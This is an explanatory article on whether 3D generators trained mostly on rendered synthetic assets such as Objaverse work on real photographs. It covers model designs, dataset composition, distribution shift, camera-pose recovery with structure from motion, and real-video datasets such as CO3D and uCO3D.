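# Do 3D generators trained on synthetic objects work on real objects, people, fabrics and buildings?

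## What are 3D generators trained on, and why might it matter?

A 3D generator is a machine learning model that produces a three-dimensional digital object from a photograph, a drawing or a sentence. Makers of games, online shop displays and robot simulators need many such objects, and a skilled artist can spend hours building one by hand, while a generator takes seconds. An image-to-3D model is a generator that takes one or a few images and returns the complete object, including the sides that no image shows.

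3D generators learn mostly from computer-rendered pictures of objects, and artists made most of those objects on a computer. People apply the models to photographs of real things, such as a shoe, a colleague, a jacket or the front of a house. There is some truth to the worry that the training objects are largely toys, game props and cartoon figures, and that the models will do badly on anything else.

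A 3D asset is a digital object with a shape and usually a surface colour. Artists most often store it as a mesh, which lists points in space (vertices) and the edges and small flat polygons (faces) that join them into a surface. Rendering means computing an image of the asset for a chosen camera and lighting, and the resulting image is also called a rendering. The camera pose is the position and orientation of the real or simulated camera when it took an image. In synthetic-only training, every image used to teach the model the 3D task is a rendering, not a photograph.

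Synthetic-only models still use features learned partly from photographs. The models below begin with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numerical features, and developers take this encoder from systems already trained on ordinary images. Only the step from those features to a 3D shape is learned entirely from renderings.

### How an asset becomes a training example

Suppose a research team wants to train on a kettle that an artist uploaded to a website for sharing 3D models. The team first gives the kettle a standard size and position. *LRM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the large reconstruction model, scaled every object to fit a box running from −1 to 1 along each axis, so a kettle, a thimble and a cathedral would all end up the same size.

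Hong and colleagues placed 32 virtual cameras at random around each asset, between 1.5 and 3 units from the centre and all facing the object. Alibaba's *G-buffer Objaverse*, a public set of renderings, instead has 38 fixed views per object: 24 from slightly above, 12 from about eye level, one from the top and one from the bottom. Because the software chose each position, the exact camera pose is known. LRM stores it as 20 numbers, of which 16 encode position and orientation and four describe the lens and the image centre. With real photographs, someone has to work out the pose afterwards.

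The lighting is usually plain. *LRM-Zero* (2024) lit every object evenly from all sides. Alibaba's team instead simulated how light bounces between surfaces. For each view, they also saved three more images, which record the albedo (surface colour without lighting), depth and surface direction at each pixel. Their full set has 30 million images and took about 2,000 GPU hours.

The software then draws the kettle on an empty background. LRM cannot represent a background, so Hong and colleagues rendered on pure white, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The whole kettle is in the frame, with no stove under it and no hand covering the handle.

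The final step pairs one of these pictures, the input, with a target that describes the whole object. Depending on the model, the target is either the pictures from the other cameras or the shape itself. The renderer supplies both without error and at almost any scale. One of the models below was trained on half a million assets with 150 views each, or about 75 million pictures.

### Two designs and the data they need

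The survey *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (Wu, Lou et al., 2026) separates feed-forward reconstruction models from latent generative models. Most image-to-3D systems that learn directly from 3D assets belong to one of these two families.

The large reconstruction model is a feed-forward design in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, maps the image to a 3D representation in a single pass. In LRM, an encoder turns each patch of the input image into features, and a decoder uses them to fill in a triplane, which is three square grids of features at right angles to one another. To calculate the colour and density at a point in space, the model projects the point onto each plane and passes the features there to a small network. Adding up these values along each pixel's line of sight gives an image from any viewpoint. The network has more than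 500 million parameters and takes about five seconds per object.

During training, the model's own 3D output goes through this process for several cameras, and the loss compares the results with the true pictures:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\Big(\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}_v, x_v) + \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{x}_v, x_v)\Big)$$

Here $x_v$ is the true picture from camera $v$ and $\hat{x}_v$ is the picture of the model's output from the same camera. MSE is the average squared difference between pixels, LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The $V$ cameras include the input camera and some randomly chosen others. The model learns most from these other cameras, because a flat cardboard cut-out of the kettle would reproduce the input view perfectly, and only the penalty from the side views rules it out.

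This design needs several images of each object and a camera pose for every image, but not the object's 3D shape. According to *Real3D* (2024), developers usually get such sets by rendering synthetic assets. Real footage also works once someone has recovered the camera poses. Hong and colleagues trained LRM, the model that gave the family its name, on both 730,648 rendered assets and videos of real objects. *PF-LRM* (2023), a related model that also estimates the camera poses of its input images, used the same mixture of about 730,000 rendered and 220,000 filmed objects.

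In one variant, *Instant3D* (2023), a modified image generator takes a sentence and draws four views of the described object in one 2 × 2 picture. A reconstruction model then takes those views as input.

The other main design is the two-stage latent flow model. *Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (Xiang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRELLIS, which many later systems build on. TRELLIS divides the box around the object into a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, or voxels, and keeps only those that touch the object's surface, on average about 20,000 of the 262,144. Each remaining cell carries a latent, a short list of numbers that describes the local shape and colour.

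Generation then runs in two steps. The first network predicts which cells are occupied, giving a blocky outline of the object. To save computation, it works on a compressed 16 × 16 × 16 version of the grid, which a decoder expands to full size. The second network generates the latents for the occupied cells, and a final decoder turns them into a mesh or Gaussian splats, which are many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any viewpoint.

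Both networks learn by flow matching. Take a clean example $x_0$, blend it with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $t$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and train the network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from data to noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2$$

where $c$ stands for the features of the input image. To make a new object, the model starts from pure noise and walks back in small steps, 50 of them in TRELLIS. Different noise gives a different result, so the model can offer several plausible backs for the same kettle. A reconstruction model gives one.

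The coarse grid limits the detail in the first step. When a standing adult of 1.8 metres fills the box, each cell is about 2.8 centimetres wide, and for a ten-metre house it is about 16 centimetres. The second step adds detail only in and around the cells that the first step filled, so it cannot restore an arm that the first step left out.

Latent flow models also need more information about each training object. Training the first step requires the true occupancy of every cell, and training the second requires features from all around the object, which Xiang and colleagues collected by rendering 150 views of each asset. An ordinary photograph doesn't provide this information, which is why latent flow models rely so heavily on digital assets, while reconstruction models can also train on video.

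Newer systems also work from coarse to fine. *SAM 3D*, a model from Meta (Chen, Chu and colleagues), first predicts a 64 × 64 × 64 shape and the object's position in the scene, then refines them. TRELLIS.2, presented by Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation*, generates coarse structure, geometry and surface material in three steps, producing assets with up to 1,536 cells per side. Its voxel format matters for cloth because, according to *Helix4D* (2026), it can represent open surfaces and thin structures, whereas several other formats require a watertight shape, one that encloses a volume.

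### Where the assets come from

For years the standard source was ShapeNet, a collection of digital models from online repositories. *ShapeNet* (2015) reports that the collection had indexed about 3 million models and sorted 220,000 of them into 3,135 categories, though researchers mostly used a cleaned subset of about 51,000 models in 55 classes. The paper describes the collection as "strongly biased towards categories of rigid man-made artifacts". It suggests this is because plants and animals are harder to build with ordinary design software, and because people who download 3D models tend to want artificial objects.

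*Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022) greatly increased the scale of 3D datasets by gathering 818,000 Creative Commons-licensed assets from Sketchfab, a website where artists publish and sell 3D models. About 160,000 people made them, mostly in the preceding ten years. Objaverse is much more varied than ShapeNet, whose models look alike because they all came from SketchUp, a program for simple architectural modelling. It includes more than 63,000 assets that their makers labelled as characters and more than 16,000 interiors such as houses, classrooms and offices. Its chairs come in Gothic, modern, Victorian, cartoon and abstract styles.

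A year later came a collection more than ten times as large. Deitke, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Objaverse-XL*, assembled 10.2 million assets from five places:

- GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, where they indexed 37 million files with 3D extensions. After they removed duplicates and files that would not open, about 5.5 million remained.
- Thingiverse, a site for 3D printing, with about 3.5 million objects. Nearly all of these lack colour, so the team gave each a random one when rendering.
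- Sketchfab, through the original Objaverse.
- Polycam, a phone app for scanning real things, with about 71,000 scans.
- The Smithsonian Institution, with 2,400 digitised artefacts.

Some of these assets are scans of real objects, and Sketchfab also has scans of buildings, cities and stadiums. Synthetic-only training therefore means that all the pictures are renderings, though some show real objects. A rendered scan of a Roman bust, for example, has the bust's real shape and surface colour under artificial light. The scans also have faults. About 38% of test renderings from Polycam assets were bad, often because nobody had filmed the back or the underside.

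Hardly any 3D generators are trained on all ten million objects in Objaverse-XL. To build TRELLIS-500K, the training set for TRELLIS, Xiang and colleagues left out the objects from Thingiverse, Polycam and the Smithsonian and added three smaller collections, mostly of furniture. They then rendered four views of each asset and used a pretrained network to score how attractive the pictures looked. They kept assets from Objaverse-XL with an average score of at least 5.5, and assets from the smaller collections with an average of at least 4.5.

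| Source | Available before the filter | Kept in TRELLIS-500K | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objaverse-XL, from Sketchfab | about 800,000 | 168,307 | 21% |
| Objaverse-XL, from GitHub | about 5.5 million | 311,843 | 6% |
| ABO (Amazon product models) | about 8,000 | 4,485 | 56% |
| 3D-FUTURE (furniture) | about 16,500 | 9,472 | 57% |
| HSSD (indoor furnishings) | about 14,000 | 6,670 | 48% |
| Total | | 500,777 | |

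The filter tends to remove crude assets, since low scores went mostly to objects with little texture or very simple geometry. It does not measure realism, so a well-painted dragon can score higher than an accurate scan of a concrete block. The dataset also leaves out Polycam and the Smithsonian, the two sources that consist mainly of scans of real things. *Text-Image Conditioned 3D Generation* (2026) still relies on it, and Chen and colleagues used it to pretrain the part of SAM 3D that predicts texture. For shape, they used a much larger set of 2.7 million meshes from Objaverse-XL and licensed sources.

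There is decent evidence that discarding low-quality assets helps. For *Objaverse++*, Lin, Bright and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to grade 10,000 Objaverse assets by hand, then trained a classifier to grade the rest. Models pretrained on the better assets beat models pretrained on the larger unfiltered set. Deitke and colleagues saw a similar effect with Zero123-XL, a model they trained on Objaverse-XL to draw a new view of an object from a single picture. Further training on a high-quality subset raised its pixel-accuracy score on scans of household objects from 18.2 to 19.9 decibels (higher is better).

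Instant3D needed even less data for its first stage, which generates four views of an object. According to *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026), this stage can be trained on as few as 10,000 of about 750,000 Objaverse assets, a little over 1%. It needed so few because it started from an existing text-to-image model that could already generate a wide range of images and only had to learn a new layout. The second stage, which builds the 3D object, used all 750,000.

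### Are the data mostly toys?

The best published count comes from *G-buffer Objaverse* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), often shortened to G-Objaverse. The team, which also produced Alibaba's renderings, sorted about 579,000 assets from the original Objaverse into ten classes by hand. The third column below leaves out the assets they classed as poor quality.

| Class | Assets | Share of all | Share without poor quality |
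|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-used objects | 220,222 | 38.0% | 46.6% |
| Buildings and outdoor | 116,545 | 20.1% | 24.7% |
| Poor quality | 107,001 | 18.5% | |
| Human shapes | 41,557 | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| Animals | 28,882 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Transport | 20,075 | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Furniture | 19,284 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Electronics | 13,252 | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Plants | 7,195 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Food | 5,314 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

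Household goods are the largest category if furniture and the very broad class of daily-used objects count as one. Buildings and outdoor scenes come second, with a fifth of the total. Human figures make up about 7%, close to the share of self-labelled characters in Objaverse as a whole (63,000 of 818,000, or just under 8%).

This table has no separate class for toys or clothing, so it doesn't show clothing's share. The nearest figure is from *JoyAI-Sim* (2026), which reports an asset library for robot simulation with 653 items of clothing among roughly 54,000 assets, or about 1.2%. That library is not a generator's training set, and it was put together for robots that handle household objects, so it only hints that separate garments are scarce.

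These counts also cover only the Sketchfab part of the data. GitHub supplied 62% of TRELLIS-500K, and what people store there may look quite different from what they publish in a portfolio.

Judged by subject, the premise is wrong or at least unproven. Even if every object in the daily-used class were a toy, toys from that class would make up just under half of the usable assets. Some toys will be in other classes, since a labeller may well file a toy lorry under transport and a doll under human shapes.

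An asset can look like a toy without depicting one if it has smooth surfaces, flat colours, rounded edges and slightly wrong proportions. A cartoon house, for example, belongs to the buildings class but looks like a toy. The G-Objaverse classes are based on what an asset depicts, not its style, so they can't show what share of assets are toy-like. The other evidence is indirect, but it suggests that many are. When Deitke and colleagues ran a face detector over Objaverse-XL, it flagged about 266,000 of the 10 million assets, and the faces often belonged to dolls, historical sculptures and human-like cartoon characters. One of the most frequent tags in the first Objaverse is "sword", an object that people model far more often than they encounter. Lin and colleagues grade assets by their usefulness for training, and give the top grade only to professionally textured assets that would fit into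 a game scene. The training data therefore contains plenty of human figures, but many of them probably have skin that looks like a statue's or a game character's.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It helps to write it down. An image depends on the shape of the object $s$, its appearance $a$ (materials, colours and the light that falls on them) and the capture conditions $c$ (where the camera stood, what got in the way, what lay behind). Let $p(s,a,c)$ be the density of these combinations in training, and $q(s,a,c)$ their density in use. Training makes the average error $\ell$ small under $p$. The user cares about the average under $q$, and the two are related by

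$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(s,a,c)}{p(s,a,c)}\,\ell\right]$$

as long as $p$ is above zero wherever $q$ is. The ratio $q/p$ tells how much more common a case is in use than in training. Errors on cases with a large ratio count heavily for the user and hardly at all in training. Where $p$ is close to zero the input is out-of-distribution, and a low training error is no evidence about it either way.

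A large ratio doesn't necessarily make a generator fail. Furniture makes up about 4% of the usable G-Objaverse assets, so the ratio for a furniture shop is around 25. But 19,000 pieces of furniture are still a lot of examples, and tables and shelves have much in common with other boxy objects. Rarity does more harm when the total number of examples is also small and nothing else in the data resembles them.

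The joint density factors as $p(s)\,p(a\mid s)\,p(c\mid s,a)$, and a shift can enter through any of the three terms.

Appearance shift is a change in $p(a\mid s)$, where the same shape has a different surface or is in different light. A steel kettle beside a sunny window is one example. Xiang and colleagues report a related limitation of TRELLIS, which does not separate lighting from surface colour and so copies the shading and highlights of the input picture permanently onto the asset. They suggest addressing this with more varied lighting in the training pictures.

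Shape shift is a change in $p(s)$. A potted fern, with its hundreds of thin curling leaves, is the kind of object that ShapeNet's makers found hard to build in design software. Plants still make up only 1.2% of the G-Objaverse assets.

Capture shift is a change in $p(c\mid s,a)$. A chair half hidden behind a table at the far end of a room has a familiar shape and colour, but is difficult because of how it appears in the picture. *Building Rome from a Single Image* (2026) notes that TRELLIS.2 learned to generate objects centred in a standard box, but not to recover their size and place in a scene. Chen and colleagues similarly say that earlier models in general struggle when an object is distant or heavily covered by others.

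Capture shift also means that class counts can be misleading. Buildings are common in Objaverse, but the usual recipe scales every asset, whether a building or a kettle, to fit the same box and renders it from all sides, often from above, against white. This shows a building the way one sees an architect's model on a table. Someone standing in the street sees a façade from below, with parked cars in front of it.

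How much these shifts hurt depends on whether a model does more than reproduce its training shapes. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing how close generated shapes and shapes held back from training lie to their nearest neighbours in the training set. A score below zero means the generated shapes are closer, which suggests copying. An older model trained only on ShapeNet chairs scored −7.0 and produced near-exact replicas. Three sizes of TRELLIS scored −0.7, −1.6 and −2.2, with the largest model copying most, and the team judged that TRELLIS generalises reasonably well. Each score is based on only 100 generated and 100 held-back shapes.

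More varied training data also seems to help. Deitke and colleagues found that Zero123-XL handled pictures of people, cartoons and sketches clearly better than the same model trained on the first Objaverse, which sometimes treated the input as a flat sheet and just tilted it. This gives some reason to hope that enough variety in rendered data will cover the real world. The copying test can't settle that, though, because the held-back TRELLIS shapes came from the same 500,000 assets as the training shapes. It only tests for copying under the training distribution $p$, and the photographs people give these models come from a different distribution, $q$.

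## Why can't these models simply learn from photographs and videos?

To some extent they can, and LRM and PF-LRM were trained partly on photographs. But a photograph doesn't come with the exact camera pose or the complete shape that a renderer supplies. The file for a snapshot of a kettle may list the focal length of the lens, but not where the photographer stood or what the far side of the kettle looks like.

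An object's 3D shape is much harder to capture than the camera poses. Large reconstruction models need only images with camera poses, which anyone can get by filming an object from several sides with a phone and letting software estimate the poses. Latent flow models such as TRELLIS need the full shape, aligned with the photograph, and that usually requires a 3D scanner. Most real training data therefore consist of video with estimated poses.

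### How software recovers camera poses

Structure from motion takes overlapping photographs of a static scene and estimates the camera pose for each one, along with a sparse set of 3D points. COLMAP is the standard program for it. For example, if someone walks around a kettle on a table and takes 40 pictures with a phone, COLMAP can estimate where the phone was and which way it was pointing for each picture.

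The software first detects features, small spots it can find again in another picture, such as a corner of the maker's logo, and describes each one with 128 numbers. A plain white kettle has almost no such spots, while a polished steel one has plenty, but many of these are reflections of the window that move across the metal as the photographer moves, so they don't mark fixed points on the kettle. COLMAP's *Tutorial* advises against textureless subjects and shiny highlights, and suggests adding posters or other background objects when a scene has too little texture.

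The software then matches the pictures by comparing their lists and pairing those that are nearly equal. Comparing every picture with every other takes a few minutes for tens of images and days or weeks for thousands, by COLMAP's estimate. Objects with repeated parts or patterns produce false pairs. A stool has several identical legs, and a vase with a regular pattern looks much the same from every side. *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) states that such look-alike structure most often makes the whole reconstruction collapse. Having few views can leave nothing to pair, because two pictures taken a quarter turn apart share so little visible surface.

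From the pairs between two pictures, the software works out the relative pose of the two cameras. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the directions in which the two cameras see the same point, and let the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ carry the first camera's coordinates into the second's. Then

$$x_2^\top [t]_\times R\, x_1 = 0$$

where $[t]_\times$ is the matrix that computes a cross product with $t$. Geometrically, the two lines of sight and the line joining the cameras lie in one plane. Each pair gives one such equation, and five good pairs are enough in principle to fix $R$ and the direction of $t$. The software tries many small random sets of pairs and keeps the pose that fits the most pairs overall, which also weeds out many false ones. If the photographer stands still and only turns the phone, $t$ is zero and the pictures contain no information about depth.

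This majority vote explains why turntables cause trouble. Many people film a small object by spinning it in front of a camera on a tripod. The object then moves relative to the camera, but the wall behind it doesn't. If the wall supplies more pairs than the object, the winning answer is that the camera never moved. According to Meshroom's *Turntable*, a manual page for another program of this kind, the background comes out fine but the object is blurry or incomplete. The page recommends moving the camera instead, or hiding the background with a mask or a smooth, evenly lit white surface.

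The white surface removes texture, which reconstruction needs most when the object is small. *Reconstructing Small 3D Objects in front of a Textured Background* (2021) points out that small objects often have repetitive structure and look nearly flat from some sides. Its method keeps a patterned background and solves for the object and the background as two separately moving bodies.

Triangulation then places each matched feature in space, at the point where the two lines of sight cross. Its precision depends on the distance $b$ between the cameras. If the software locates a feature with an error of $e$ pixels, the error in depth is roughly

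$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{f\,b}\,e$$

where $Z$ is the distance to the object and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Take a kettle two metres away, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an error of one pixel. Cameras 10 centimetres apart then give a depth error of 4 centimetres, and cameras a metre apart give 4 millimetres. Wide spacing helps triangulation but hurts matching, so a good capture needs many pictures in between. COLMAP asks for every part of the object to appear in at least three. Pan and colleagues explain why: two views leave the distance between the cameras undetermined, and it takes a third overlapping view to put all the pairs on one common scale.

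Small errors pile up as the software adds pictures, so it finishes by adjusting everything together. This step, called bundle adjustment, solves

$$\min_{\{P_i\},\{X_j\}} \sum_{i,j} \rho\big(\|\pi(P_i, X_j) - x_{ij}\|^2\big)$$

where $\pi(P_i, X_j)$ is the spot at which camera $P_i$ would see the 3D point $X_j$, $x_{ij}$ is the spot at which the photograph shows it, and $\rho$ limits the influence of bad matches. The step improves an answer that is already nearly right. With too few matches, many answers fit about equally well, and with enough false ones it can settle on a wrong answer.

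Every step relies on the scene staying still. A dog, a curtain in a draught or a person shifting their weight breaks that assumption, because no single 3D point matches the position of a feature on, say, a moving sleeve in every frame. This is a particular problem for clothes and people.

In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with about 40 million internet-style videos and kept about 800,000, or 2%. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, rejected half as too hard to reconstruct, for reasons such as cuts between clips, extreme blur and heavy watermarks. It classed another 40% as likely to give poor accuracy, for example because the camera moved too little or the surfaces were too plain or repetitive. The remaining 10% went through structure from motion and a series of strict checks, one of which removed any video where fewer than 99.5% of the frames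 received a pose.

The team chose quality over quantity, so a more lenient filter would have kept more. It also masked out people, cars and other things that might move before matching, and discarded depth labels in regions that were probably moving. Data made this way comes from real cameras, but it has its own distribution shift because it probably contains too few steel kettles, white mugs and moving things.

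### What a small pose error does to training

A camera with focal length $f$ records a point at sideways offset $X$ and distance $Z$ at pixel position $u = fX/Z$, measured from the image centre. For example, $f$ might be 1,000 pixels, COLMAP's recommended starting guess for an 800-pixel-wide image from an unknown lens (1.25 times the longer side).

For a camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels, if the estimated orientation is off by 1 degree, a point near the centre of the image shifts by $1000 \times \tan 1° \approx 17$ pixels. If the estimated position is off sideways by 1 centimetre and the object is 2 metres away, the shift is $1000 \times 0.01 / 2 = 5$ pixels. A kettle 30 centimetres tall at that distance is 150 pixels tall in the image, so the 1-degree error moves it by more than a tenth of its height. A handle 2 centimetres thick is 10 pixels wide, so the same error moves it by more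 than its full width.

An error that all the cameras share does little harm, since it only moves or turns the object as a whole. The damage comes from errors that differ from one camera to the next. During training, the model's output goes through the recorded camera and the loss compares the result with the photograph. Call the picture that the recorded camera should have taken $x(u)$. The actual photograph is then $x(u+\delta)$, where the shift $\delta$ depends on the pose error. Nothing in the input image tells the model what $\delta$ is, and across many objects it varies at random. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is

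$$\hat{x}(u) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\,[\,x(u+\delta)\,]$$

This is the true picture averaged over all the shifts, so it is blurred. The thin handle becomes a wide, half-transparent smear. A model trained on such targets learns to produce blurry surfaces even when the photographs are sharp. The effect is worst for laces, straps, railings and printed text, which are narrower than the typical shift.

### Problems that remain when the poses are right

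Photographs don't reveal size. If every distance in a scene grows by a factor $s$, each point's pixel position stays the same, because $f(sX)/(sZ) = fX/Z$. A doll's house filmed up close and a real house filmed from across the street can therefore give identical pictures. Structure from motion also has no natural origin or axes, and its result leaves seven numbers unknown, three for rotation, three for position and one for scale.

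Artists' modelling programs have a built-in vertical axis, so most kettles made in them stand upright, and developers can easily scale them to fit a standard box. A kettle reconstructed from photographs may lie on its side and be any size. A network can much more easily learn that kettles have flat bottoms and spouts near the top if "bottom" and "top" mean the same thing in every example. *DT-NVS* (2025), a method for drawing new views of filmed scenes, notes that many diffusion models assume aligned scenes and so don't suit unaligned real captures.

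Many people also film only part of an object, because it stands against a wall or because they think half a circle is enough. Such a video gives the model no views of the back to learn from, so it does less to rule out a flat shape, like a cardboard cutout of a kettle. Even a video taken all the way round a kettle on a table doesn't show its underside.

Finally, real footage has a background. Most object models need the object alone, so someone has to outline it in every frame, and errors in that outline, called a mask, become errors in the training target. If masks cut off a mug's handle, for example, the model learns to leave handles out. Masks that are inconsistent between frames also make the targets contradict one another, much as bad poses do.

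### CO3D, MVImgNet and uCO3D

Three collections of filmed objects supply much of the real training data. Meta released CO3D in 2021. According to *Common Objects in 3D* (2021), researchers were then training and testing their models mostly on synthetic data, or on real data for single categories such as birds or chairs. *MVImgNet* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second collection, also called MVImgNet. *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (Liu, Tayal and colleagues) then introduced uCO3D, also from Meta.

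| Dataset | Objects | Categories | Coverage | Pose software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO3D | about 19,000 | 50 | full circle | COLMAP |
| CO3Dv2 (enlarged version) | about 40,000 | 50 | full circle | COLMAP |
| MVImgNet | about 220,000 | 238 | part of each object | COLMAP |
| uCO3D | about 170,000 | 1,070 | full circle at varying heights | VGGSfM |

The number of usable pictures per object differs a lot. Meta AI's *Common Objects in 3D* (2021) page lists 1.5 million frames with camera poses for CO3D, or about 80 per video. It lists 3D point clouds for only 5,625 of the 18,619 videos. MVImgNet has about 30 images per object, and uCO3D has poses for 200 frames of each video, which would come to about 34 million in all. MVImgNet's larger successor, *MVImgNet2.0* (2024), reports 520,000 objects in 515 categories, most of them filmed from all sides.

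The number of filmed real objects therefore nearly matches the roughly 500,000 digital assets that TRELLIS trained on. Each filmed object is less useful than a digital one, because it comes with estimated camera poses and no complete surface. The range of objects is also narrower than you might expect from the total, because volunteers and paid workers film what they can walk around with a phone, which favours shoes and suitcases over houses.

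Turning video into something like rendered data takes a lot of work, as the making of uCO3D shows. Liu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to film all the way round objects, as in a turntable video. They took the object categories from LVIS, an image dataset designed to cover rare things as well as common ones. Workers had to move the phone up and down in a sine wave as they circled the object, so the videos also show it from higher and lower angles than the plain circle used for CO3Dv2. A person then checked every video for resolution and full coverage. More than 60% of the videos are at least 1080p, compared with 33% in CO3Dv2.

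The team cut out the object by giving its category name to a text-guided version of Segment Anything, a general image segmentation model. It then steadied the outlines with a second network that tracks objects through video. CO3Dv2 had used a simpler smoothing method that often left the outlines flickering.

Liu and colleagues estimated the camera poses with VGGSfM, a learned version of structure from motion, using 200 evenly spaced frames per video. They consider it more accurate and robust than COLMAP. VGGSfM also gave them a sparse point cloud, which they made denser by triangulating more points.

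The next job was to put all the objects into a common frame. The supplement to *UnCommon Objects in 3D* describes four steps:

1. Find the direction of gravity by assuming that people hold their phones level, so that the cameras' sideways tilt averages out near zero.
2. Move the point cloud so that its horizontal median is at the origin, and scale it so that its coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.
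3. Turn it about the vertical axis until its longest horizontal direction (its principal component) lines up with a fixed axis.
4. Shift it up or down until the ground is at height zero.

These steps make the objects comparable but don't recover all that an artist's file contains. Real size remains unknown. The third step finds a shoe's long axis but not which end is the toe, and the direction it gives for a round vase is arbitrary.

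Last, the team fitted a set of Gaussian splats to each video. Bad camera poses make splats render poorly from new viewpoints, so the team used rendering quality, along with a learned check of camera quality, to test the poses. The splats also provided training images. Instant3D-style generators need pictures from four standard viewpoints, which hand-held videos don't provide. Liu and colleagues rendered the aligned splats from those viewpoints, discarded renderings that matched the object's caption poorly, and trained a text-to-3D generator on the rest. It gave more realistic results for real objects than a generator trained on synthetic assets.

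This method is limited because the resulting pictures are renderings of a reconstruction. They keep the real object's colours, wear and lighting, but they also reproduce any error in the poses or masks. The underside, which nobody filmed, is missing or guessed.

### Learning from video without recorded poses

The other way to use more video is to stop depending on structure from motion. Researchers have tried having the model work out the camera poses during training, avoiding poses altogether, and replacing the slow software with a fast network.

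Smith, Du and colleagues (2023), in *FlowCam*, took an early step of the first sort. An existing network estimates optical flow, meaning how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. FlowCam also predicts a rough 3D surface for each frame, so every pair of matching pixels becomes a pair of 3D points $(x_i, x'_i)$. The camera motion $P$ is then the rigid movement that best lines them up:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \sum_i w_i\,\|x_i - P x'_i\|^2$$

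The weights $w_i$ are also learned, and are low for moving objects and unreliable regions such as the sky. This problem has an exact solution, so the error in the re-rendered video can be backpropagated through it to improve both the surfaces and the poses. The method never uses pose labels.

Smith and colleagues trained FlowCam on CO3D, house tours and driving videos. On CO3D clips of about 200 frames, a standard camera-tracking program, ORB-SLAM3, lost track in about half, while FlowCam returned camera poses for all of them. Its images were rough, at 21.1 decibels for ten CO3D categories, or a typical pixel error of about 9% of the brightness range. FlowCam was also tested only on producing other frames of the same clip, not a complete object.

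*UVRM* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the models in question here. It is a reconstruction model that turns a video into a triplane without estimating the poses of the video frames. During training, it renders its own output from random viewpoints, adds noise, and passes the result to the new-view generator Zero123. With one video frame as a reference, Zero123 predicts how to remove the noise, and that prediction is used to make the rendering look more like the same object. Every few thousand steps, Zero123 also removes all the noise from some renderings. The pose of each cleaned picture is known exactly because its viewpoint was chosen for the rendering, so these pictures can serve as ordinary training targets.

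The tests were small. Kao and colleagues used 20 objects from the food class of G-Objaverse, 128 objects in a larger run that took about three days on four graphics processors, and videos of real fire hydrants from CO3D, for which they show example reconstructions. On the food objects, UVRM scored 16.5 decibels, against 14.5 for Zero123-XL alone. They report training time as reconstruction time per object, which suggests that they tested the model on the same objects it trained on. The same model learned faster and reached higher quality when it had the true poses, and they had not yet scaled the method up to a large reconstruction model. UVRM also depends on synthetic data, since Zero123 learned from rendered assets what the unseen sides of objects look like.

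Work since then has mostly concerned scenes, and aims to recover the surfaces that the cameras saw. *E-RayZer* (2025) trains a reconstruction model from scratch without 3D labels, on the argument that COLMAP's poses can be inaccurate and hold supervised models back. *From None to All* (2026) learns Gaussian splats and cameras together, including the focal length, which several earlier "pose-free" methods needed as an input. *Scalable Adaptation of 3D Geometric Foundation Models via Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts a model already trained for 3D to unlabelled internet videos of static scenes. None of these methods generates the parts of an object that no camera saw.

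Feed-forward pose estimators are the most practical alternative so far. These networks take a set of pictures and return the camera poses, and usually depth, in one pass. Their clearest advantage is speed. *Deep Bundle Adjustment* (2026) timed VGGT, a network with about 1.2 billion parameters, at about 0.2 seconds for ten frames of a scene, compared with 10 seconds for VGGSfM.

Pan and colleagues compared them with classical structure from motion on CO3Dv2, so their results are directly relevant to object data. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the larger of two errors for each pair of images, the rotation error and the error in the direction of movement. A method that was off by 1.5 degrees on every pair would score 50 under a 3-degree limit. Each table cell gives the score under a 3-degree limit, then under a 30-degree limit. The network tested is π³, a successor to VGGT.

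| Method | 10 images | 20 images | 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, hand-designed features | 25.8 / 42.1 | 35.1 / 53.9 | 50.0 / 73.3 |
| Classical, learned features | 20.6 / 35.0 | 40.8 / 64.0 | 52.9 / 80.7 |
| π³ | 48.2 / 89.9 | 46.4 / 89.2 | 47.1 / 89.3 |
| π³, then bundle adjustment | 55.3 / 90.1 | 59.4 / 90.9 | 60.5 / 91.2 |

With ten images of an object, the classical method often fails outright, while π³ gets nearly every pose roughly right. With forty, the classical method catches up under the strict limit, and π³ benefits from the extra images only after bundle adjustment refines its poses. The strict column calls for some caution because CO3Dv2's reference poses came from COLMAP and may account for part of the measured error.

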